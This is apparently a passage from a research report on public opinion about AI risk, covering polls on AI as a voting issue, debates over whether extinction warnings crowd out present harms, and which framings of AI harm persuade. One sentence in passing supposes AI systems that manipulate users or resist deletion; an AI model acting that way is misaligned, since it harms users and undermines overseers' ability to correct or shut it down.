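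Republicans are less worried than Democrats about most of these harms. In the ABC poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, and the gap on inequality was wider, at 36% to 66%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious. Readers don't seem to simply adopt the priorities of their side's press, since right-wing outlets gave extinction a larger share of their AI coverage than left-wing ones did up to 2024. Donald Trump calling warnings about AI a "hoax" in 2026 may have influenced Republicans more than that earlier coverage.

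People also expect AI to hurt the country more than it hurts them. Nearly eight in ten adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In the ABC poll, half of adults called AI good for them personally. Given what McCombs found about personal relevance, this gap may help explain why AI ranks so low among the issues people vote on.

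### How many voters put AI first?

*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey conducted October 8–12, shortly before the November 3 congressional elections. In the survey, 35% of U.S. adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. These figures imply that the average respondent named more than three of the five issues, so naming AI did not mean that it would decide a person's vote.

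Polls that allow only two choices give much lower numbers. In the survey for *The Argument*, 6% of registered voters put AI in their top two issues. In a July poll from the news company Puck (2026), 2% of voters ranked AI first and 2% ranked it second, for a total of 4%.

Gallup (2026) asks people to name the most important problem without giving them a list, then sorts their answers into categories. The category that would hold most answers about AI, "advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% in April. In the other six months from January to July it stayed below 0.5%, which is fewer than six people in a sample of 1,200.

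| What the poll asked | How people could answer | Who answered in 2026 | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important issues for their vote | Several issues | 1,119 adults, October | 35% |
| Importance of data-center construction to their vote for Congress | A rating | Registered voters, October | 30% "extremely important" |
| Their top issues | Two issues | 3,008 registered voters, May–June | 6% |
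| Most important issues facing the country | First and second choice from a list | Voters, July | 4% |
| Most important problem facing the country | In their own words | 1,200 adults, July | Below 0.5% |

Most of the drop from 35% to 6% probably comes from limiting the number of choices. The further drop to below 0.5% probably comes from removing the list, because people who recognize AI as important when they see it listed may not think of it unprompted. Gallup accepts more than one answer, but people gave an average of only 1.33 in July.

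Gallup's categories could hide some concern about AI. For example, Gallup might count an answer like "robots taking our jobs" under unemployment. But only 1% of people were in that category in July, so even if all of them had AI in mind, the total for AI would be under 2%. The question also asks about the country today, and Yeager and colleagues found that this wording makes people less likely to mention future global dangers.

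The response format seems to matter more than who was polled. The table's lowest and highest figures for AI itself both come from samples of all adults, and the two polls of voters fall in between.

Timing is harder to rule out, because AP-NORC conducted its interviews after the September warnings and the other three general polls came before them. Part of the 35% could therefore reflect a real rise. If so, the rise doesn't seem to have made AI the top issue for many people. The Republican polling firm Cygnal put AI at 1% after the election.

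In an October Gallup survey of registered voters, 30% called data centers extremely important to their vote. That is a narrower subject than AI as a whole, and respondents could rate it highly without ranking it above other issues. In the same survey, 47% called the situation in Iran extremely important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), Gallup's report on the survey, lists the economy, health care and the war as the top issues. Still, 30% is high for an issue about one type of building. Data centers are built in specific places, and Quinnipiac found that 72% of adults would oppose one in their community. Some voters may call the issue extremely important because they want the construction jobs, but there can't be many of them, since only 21% of adults favor a local data center.

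AI can outrank issues that have shaped American elections for decades and still be a priority for few voters. In April 2026, Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI outranked guns, climate and abortion as an issue, but all three were near the bottom of the list that year. In Puck's July poll, 4% of voters put AI in their top two issues, compared with 2% each for gun rights and abortion and 6% for the environment and climate change.

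Questions about hypothetical candidates produce the largest numbers. In its *AI Polling Memo* (2026), Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, cites a finding that 76% of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". This description gives voters a reason to agree and leaves out everything else about the candidate, such as their party and their position on the cost of living.

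### Why does so much fear move so few votes?

Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seem only slightly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a top issue. In results from *The Argument*, 27 of every 100 voters think extinction is likely, but 25 of them leave AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2, or roughly 7% of the 27. Since 6 of every 100 voters rank AI in their top two, the other 4 must come from the 73 who don't call extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of that group. These figures are approximate because of rounding.

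Jain argues that the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some people may also feel that they can do nothing about it. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

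Most adults don't trust either party more than the other on AI, so fear of AI gives them little reason to choose between the two. In the September AP-NORC survey, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Under the voting model described earlier, if Nora's neighbor is in either group, she could become twice as afraid of AI and still vote the same way.

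The same survey found that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Another AP-NORC survey found that 64% disapproved of his performance overall, so the AI figure may mostly reflect general dislike of Trump and may not give the Democrats an opening on AI in particular.

### Is the rest of the world as worried?

Richer countries tend to be more worried about AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which wealthy countries with many daily AI users were more fearful about the future. Gallup called this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". Ipsos's 2026 survey of attitudes to AI in 32 countries likewise found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

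This counts against the idea that people fear AI mainly because they haven't tried it, though comparisons between countries can't show whether the people in a country who fear AI are the ones who use it every day. Americans may also be pessimistic about AI partly because they are pessimistic about many things, a pattern Piper and Pearman found in North American news outlets.

There are fewer good figures on salience outside the United States. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports on a version of the open question that Gallup put to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. The economy was the most common answer worldwide, but people in the United States and eight other countries most often named politics. The interviews ended before news coverage of AI surged in 2026, but they suggest that a politician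 abroad who campaigned on AI would have to compete with wages and prices for voters' attention, as one in the United States would.

### What can each measure predict?

High public concern is a fair guide to which positions a politician can safely take. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of adults said it was important for the country to set up guardrails for AI. Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, had the support of 86%, with 9% opposed. A legislator who voted for such standards would risk little public backlash, at least until opponents ran advertisements about the cost.

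People's concern about AI is a worse guide to which policy they want. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Some supporters of a pause would apparently accept a slowdown instead. Campaigners who cite the 48% as a mandate for a pause may lose much of that support once a milder bill is available.

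The top-two figures give a rough upper limit on how many people might choose a candidate because of AI. Suppose 6% of voters did so and split 60 to 40 (an invented split) in favor of the candidate with the stricter AI policy. That candidate would gain 3.6 points and the opponent 2.4. The net gain of 1.2 points would decide only a very close race. The 35% from AP-NORC is better read as the share of people who might listen to a candidate talk about AI, while the data-center rating is most relevant in places where a company wants to build a data center.

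None of these measures is much use for predicting what happens after a shock. A voter who ranks AI fifteenth today is ranking it before she has noticed it affecting her. Jain compares AI to abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationwide. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but gave little sign beforehand of how badly it would hurt Republicans.

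## Does attention to extinction risk crowd out present harms?

Warnings about extinction don't seem to make people less worried about the harms AI is causing now. They might still take up news space, or the time and money of governments and foundations, but there is much less evidence on that. *Crowding out* means that one issue loses attention because another has gained it. Causation is hard to establish, since coverage of bias could fall in the same month that coverage of extinction rises without either change causing the other.

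### The charge

Complaints that talk of extinction is a distraction became common in spring 2023, after the pause letter and after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should not mistake science fiction for science, and that experts had been warning about AI's existing harms for years. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first diverts money and legislators' attention from real ones.

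The best-known version of the crowding-out argument is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its first main objection is that picturing AI as all-powerful encourages countries to race to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating tech companies. Its second is that this picture lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about AI.

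Both objections could hold even if public attention were unlimited. For example, a company could profit from talk of extinction while reporters wrote as much about bias as before. But such talk apparently does not suit every tech company, because Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also complained that speculation about the future could crowd out more immediate problems.

Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, make the fullest argument about attention itself. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that making extinction a global priority would have to divert effort from privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They reason that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from each other about what to attend to, so their attention concentrates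 on the same issues. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but is so unlikely that governments spend little to prevent it.

Richards and colleagues object to ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though they don't want research on it to stop and grant that the topic draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. Critics of the May 2023 extinction statement argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They said that company heads who thought their current systems might soon kill everyone should have been shutting down their data centers.

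### Price's reply

The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial, first with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) and then alone in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The second title is his slogan for the risk management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers at the agency thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. Price suggests a much stricter limit of 1 in 10 million for a technology that might kill everyone, a figure taken very roughly from commercial aviation. With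 eight billion people alive, even that risk means 800 expected deaths.

Price argues that the two sides therefore carry different burdens of proof. People who take extinction seriously need only show that it isn't wildly improbable, while those who set it aside have to be almost certain that it won't happen. According to Price, *Nature*'s editors, who called such concerns "fearmongering", had assembled no expertise that could justify that certainty.

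Richards and colleagues had already objected that if people must prepare for any sufficiently terrible outcome, however unlikely, they could never stop preparing for imaginary disasters. Price accepts this worry as reasonable for tiny probabilities but replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction. So the two sides disagree mostly about how likely the disaster is, and the asteroid comparison looks fair if the chance is one in a billion but fails if it is 5%.

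Even if Price is right about all of this, attention to extinction risk could still distract from present harms, because his rule shows only that extinction deserves some attention. He recognizes that time and money are limited and recommends that a single community of researchers work on both problems. It is an empirical question whether attention to one actually reduces attention to the other.

### Is attention a fixed pie?

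The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) proposed the classic theory of how public problems compete for attention. They treat attention as a scarce resource, allocated in "public arenas" such as the news media. Each arena can hold only a limited number of problems at once, and a problem needs fresh drama to keep its place. A problem that succeeds in one arena can gain attention in another, as when a news story leads to a hearing. People attend first to problems that affect them directly, and only then give what Hilgartner and Bosk call "surplus compassion" to other problems.

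Zhu (1992) turned this idea into a model of agenda-setting in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*. An American network newscast at the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, so adding one meant dropping or shortening another. Zhu argued that more channels would not solve this, because viewers' time and mental capacity stay the same.

With one competing issue, Zhu's model is:

ΔP = b × M × Q − c × N × P

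P is the percentage of people who call an issue the country's most important problem, and Q is the percentage who name its rival. M is the amount of news about the issue, and N is the amount about the rival. The first term is the number of people who switch from the rival to the issue, and the second is the number who switch from the issue to the rival. The constants b and c measure how persuasive the news about each issue is.

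As an invented example, suppose 20% of people name the budget deficit and 30% name a war. In one week there are 10 news stories about the deficit and 40 about the war, and b and c are both 0.001. The deficit gains 0.001 × 10 × 30 = 0.3 points and loses 0.001 × 40 × 20 = 0.8 points, so its share falls by half a point.

Zhu tested the model on American news and polls from June 1990 to April 1991, using the deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. News about the deficit drew public concern away from the war, and vice versa, as the theory predicts. But news about either one increased concern about the recession. Zhu's explanation is that reporters often speculated about what the deficit or the war would do to the economy.

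The test has two weaknesses. Zhu had only 16 polls and filled in the weeks between them to get 48 data points. The polls also asked for the most important problem, and when most people give a single answer, one problem's share can hardly rise without another's falling. The test is good evidence that issues compete for priority, but it doesn't show that anyone worried less about the deficit because of the war. Peng and Zhu later studied the American public agenda from 1958 to 2020 in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (2022). They found that competition between issues prevailed over cooperation, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022).

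Attention to extinction and job loss could rise together, as with the war and the recession, since a reporter who interviews Hinton about extinction may well ask about jobs too. But attention to one account of a problem can also reduce attention to another. After the *Sewol* ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, researchers tracked four months of Twitter posts, blogs and online news. When attention to the government's part in the disaster rose, attention to the ferry's owner fell, in outlets on both the left and the right.

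### Do people run out of worry?

The *finite pool of worry* is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear weakens old ones. It became a popular explanation for why concern about climate change faded after the 2008 recession. The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test because it was an enormous new threat that arrived within weeks.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their answers did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. The average answer to the fourth, which concerned "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% said COVID-19.

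Attention to climate change did fall, however. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing "climate" dropped by more than half. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found an even steeper drop on Facebook in the United States, where links about climate change fell from 0.25% of all shared links to 0.05% in the spring of 2020. Their share rebounded briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

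*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An earlier poster from the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), also reports that people who grew more worried about the virus tended to grow more worried about climate change. Media attention to unemployment and the economy, both plainly affected by the virus, rose along with attention to the virus itself.

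Some evidence does support a finite pool. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022) reports that on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. An analysis of nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found a similar pattern that weakened after 2020. But software that counts emotional words measures only what people post. The most anxious users may have been posting about the virus instead, without worrying any less about the climate. The surveys are better evidence about worry because they asked people directly, and Evensen and colleagues asked the same people twice.

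Many worries about AI are only a few years old, so they could still be easier to displace than worry about climate change. Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate change had become a "permanent member" of people's worries by 2020, which it may not have been in 2008. Worry about a risk could also fade if people pay it little attention for a long time. In CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020), the psychologist Leaf Van Boven describes experiments in which turning people's attention to an environmental risk, even momentarily, made it seem more frightening.

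### What do extinction headlines do?

The most direct test of the claim that attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards.

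Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about catastrophe, a second read five about present harms such as bias, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

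Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi focus on three ratings: how capable AI is of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how big its impact would be if it happened. They asked about capability in Study 1 but later realized that the question mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about those separately in Study 2 and used all three ratings in Study 3.

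The extinction headlines did frighten people about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction charge predicts that ratings of present harms would fall at the same time. These are the results, compared with the group that read nothing:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
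|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

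A P value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upward because they were testing 69 hypotheses, and a few would fall below 0.05 by chance.

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is statistically significant after the adjustment. The seventh is a drop in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly misses significance. This might be a contrast effect, in which losing a job seems less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction, but it did not recur in the larger Study 3. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for Study 3 of about −0.18 to +0.40, which includes a small drop but excludes one of 0.42.

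In Study 3, people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people dismiss bias or job loss. "Do not distract", in the paper's title, is a slightly stronger claim than that evidence supports. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

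The experiment also did not test much of what the critics feared. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, while the critics were complaining about months of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi asked for both ratings and rankings in the first two studies, but their published test of the critics' claim about distraction uses the ratings, which measure concern rather than priority. An experiment on ordinary adults also can't show what a senator's staff or a foundation will do.

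The 2026 polls described earlier give some evidence about the effects of longer exposure. After the September warnings, Americans were still far more worried about jobs than about extinction, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March. Other AI news over those months could have hidden a small effect, but the polls would probably have shown a large drop in concern about everyday harms.

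### Did extinction take over the news?

Extinction risk made up too little of AI coverage up to late 2024 to displace much, even though news space, at least on a front page, is more limited than people's capacity to worry. It came up in only about 7% of the harm-reporting articles in the 27-country sample. Even if each of those had replaced an article about another AI harm, removing them all would have made room for at most 8% more articles about other harms. The real loss must have been smaller, because some of those articles also covered other harms, and some took space that would otherwise have gone to unrelated news.

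Judging by COVID-19, a story may have to be much larger than another to crowd it out. In the months when British tweets about climate change fell by more than half, tweets containing "covid" outnumbered those containing "climate" by more than twenty to one. Extinction risk never had such a large lead over AI's other harms, though the balance may have been different in particular weeks, such as the one after the extinction statement, which an average over almost three years would hide.

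An analysis of Google searches since January 2022 is consistent with this. Someone who worked in AI governance, and who leaned toward the side worried about extinction, posted it in late 2023. It adjusted for changes in overall interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical swing) in searches about extinction risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. For most other topics and critics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Several well-known critics of extinction talk also gained Twitter followers faster during and after spring 2023.

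This is weak evidence, as the analyst admitted, because the method works only if nothing else drove both kinds of search. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. But a severe loss of interest in present harms should have been visible, and interest in most of them grew.

### Who loses time and money?

The critics' case is stronger for institutions, which have fixed budgets and calendars. If a legislative committee has six hearing days for AI and spends four on testing the most advanced models, only two are left for companion chatbots like Nora's. But without extinction warnings, the committee might have set aside only two days for AI in total, in which case the warnings took no time away from chatbots. Crowding out depends on whether the total attention institutions give to AI is fixed, and in 2023 that total was growing fast.

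The late-2023 analysis also covered policy and funding. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. Members of Congress had introduced bipartisan bills since June on subjects like deepfakes and workers' rights.

The best evidence for crowding out was the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This division of labor is sensible if those other bodies do the work, but if they don't, present harms will be neglected, as the critics predicted.

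Grants to critics of talk about extinction risk increased. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, up from $1 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

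These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not a slower or subtler loss. Foundations plan grants months ahead, and the ones that fund this work already cared about present harms. Some may have given more because extinction was getting so much attention. The analysis also had no data on experts' time, which may be the scarcest resource. A foundation can double a grant in a year, but training someone to audit AI systems takes longer, and an auditor who spends time testing for dangerous capabilities has less time to test for racial bias.

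### Could present harms crowd out extinction?

Attention to present harms can also crowd out extinction risk, and Hilgartner and Bosk's theory gives a reason to expect this. If people deal first with what affects them directly, a parent like Nora's will think about the chatbot on her daughter's phone well before she thinks about human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could have tested this, since one group read only about present harms, but their article concentrates on the effects of extinction headlines.

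Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) describes how AI safety was a focus of international summits in 2023 and 2024, before policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. Brookings welcomed the change for now because it considered resources limited and other risks more urgent. Critics made the same argument in 2023, and it seems to have prevailed in Paris. But governments may also have lost interest in extinction risk for reasons unrelated to present harms, such as wanting AI companies to invest in their countries.

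Extinction risk and present harms may each lose more attention to issues outside AI than to each other. Hardly any American voters rank AI as their top issue, so a campaigner against biased hiring software who won over everyone worried about extinction would still gain very few people who consider it their top issue.

Work on one AI harm can help with another. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argue that tackling AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price cites the related point that decisions about a technology today can restrict later choices. A rule requiring companies to test whether their chatbots manipulate users, for example, would protect Nora and also produce evidence about systems that resist deletion.

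Other measures advance one aim but hinder the other, however much attention each receives. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on openly releasing AI models and their training data. Such limits make sense to someone who fears an AI that spreads beyond human control. But they could also interfere with rules meant to make AI more transparent or to prevent monopolies, so a legislator who cared equally about both dangers would still have to choose.

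## Why do some framings of AI harm persuade more people than others?

Framings of AI harm seem to persuade people most when the harm is close to their own lives, has a victim they can picture and comes from a company they can blame. Human extinction is more frightening than any other AI harm but mostly lacks these features. Experiments support parts of this explanation, but most measured opinions soon after people read a message. When researchers measured the opinions of some participants in the largest experiment again about two months later, the effects had disappeared.

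### Dread and unfamiliarity

People fear some technologies far more than their death tolls would suggest. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and other psychologists had people rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine qualities. These included whether people take on the risk voluntarily and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Two factors explained much of the pattern in the ratings. Risks scored high on *dread* if they seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening on a gut level. They scored high on *unknown risk* if they were new, involuntary, delayed or poorly understood.

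*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online and found the same two factors, with dread now having more influence. On a scale where the least risky item got 10, participants gave nuclear power an average risk rating of 64 and motor vehicles 50, even though motor vehicles kill and injure many more people every year.

AI was the least familiar and most uncertain of the digital hazards that people rated in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025). Experience seems to reduce the fear. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, found that trying generative AI made people more positive about it but also more supportive of progressive social policy. People can therefore grow comfortable with a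 technology and still want the government to do more.

Fear can also grow as people talk. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed that social and cultural processes can turn a risk that experts consider minor into a major public concern. To test how this happens, Jagiello and Hills, in *Bad News Has Wings*, gave people balanced information and had them pass it from one person to the next. They concluded that dread helps amplify a risk as word of it spreads.

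Extinction usually ranks near the bottom in polls on AI, even though it is a dreaded and unfamiliar harm, partly because most Americans don't consider it likely. Dread may make extinction gripping for people who already find it plausible without persuading anyone else that it could happen. People also weigh their fears against AI's usefulness. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people's opinions of AI depended more on how useful they thought it was than on how much harm they feared.

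### Victims, closeness, blame and remedies

One named victim can move people more than statistics about many victims. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who had just earned five dollars gave an average of $2.38 to charity after reading about one hungry girl, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. But Maier, Wong and Feldman found no such effect when they repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2023.

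*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, then rose in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. People in focus groups repeatedly brought up Raine and Sewell Setzer, another boy who had died. This evidence is suggestive, but search data can't show whether people responded to a named victim or to the death of a child.

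Closeness matters partly because people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nobody has any experience they can relate to an AI takeover. It also seems far off because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. The 1983 television film *The Day After* seems to count against their argument, since it affected public opinion about nuclear war even though its viewers had never lived through one. They respond that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If so, a catastrophic risk can feel close once people have seen a smaller version of it.

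A framing also needs to give people someone to blame other than themselves. Job loss often doesn't. Members of the same focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely connected the threat of losing them to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A parent whose child has come to depend on a chatbot, as Nora's has, is more likely to blame the company that made it.

Messages that offer a remedy give people something to support. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, frightening messages about catastrophic AI risk raised people's sense of danger the most, but hopeful messages raised support for regulation the most, partly by making people more confident that it would work. Frightening messages did, however, have the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. People also have to believe that existing rules fall short. *Understanding support for AI regulation*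 (2025) found that Europeans' support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether they thought current regulation was adequate.

Politicians have no agreed remedy for job losses from AI. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on several 2026 campaigns, admitted this at a *Newsweek* webinar a week after the election. He suggested worker training and rules on AI-related layoffs, but conceded that it would be hard to prove which layoffs AI had caused (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

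### How do five AI harms compare?

The ratings below are analysis, not survey results, and someone else could reasonably change several of them.

| Harm | Dread | Unfamiliarity | Identifiable victims | Closeness | Someone to blame | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot harm to children | High | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Data centers | Low | Medium | Low | High | High | High |
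| Extinction | High | High | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Job loss | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Bias | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Harm to children involves identifiable victims, products already in the home and familiar remedies such as age checks. Data centers rarely frighten people deeply, but each has a known location and owner, and a town can refuse to allow one. Bias has real victims, but someone denied a mortgage may never learn that software was involved.

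If "high" counts for 2 points and "medium" for 1, harm to children scores 11 out of 12, data centers 7, extinction 6, and job loss and bias 5 each. The total for job loss is clearly too low as a prediction of public concern, since Americans worry about job loss far more than about extinction. Closeness probably matters much more than dread, and the list leaves out how likely people think each harm is. The totals may better predict whether people act, because workers who fear for their jobs but see no remedy have little to campaign for.

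### What have advocacy groups' message tests found?

Advocacy groups test messages to learn what helps their cause, so they have reason to ask questions that produce useful answers. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public against AI's most severe risks, including extinction. Their main result is more credible because it was unfavorable to the message closest to those concerns.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

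Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and extinction did worst, with extinction last. The three messages about children scored more alike than those on any other theme, so their high average didn't depend on a single message. The mental health average was pulled down sharply by one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

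The test ranks messages only against each other, so a message could come first without persuading anyone. It also relies on people's guesses about what would persuade them and does not measure whether they later sign a petition or call a legislator.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* covers another advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters. Support for AI oversight ranged from 78% under the most popular framing to 59% under the least popular, which was national-security testing of the most capable models. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two under every framing. But someone can favor oversight in general and still oppose a particular kind of testing, so part of the 19-point range may reflect differences between the policies rather than their framing.

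### Do warnings about catastrophe change minds?

A long, live argument can change some people's minds, at least briefly. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

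*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

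| How much people had heard about the topic | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views shifted most, possibly because the arguments were new to them. The experts' decline comes from just two people. The study had no control group, and Soares, the speaker, co-wrote it. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was unusual in that 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

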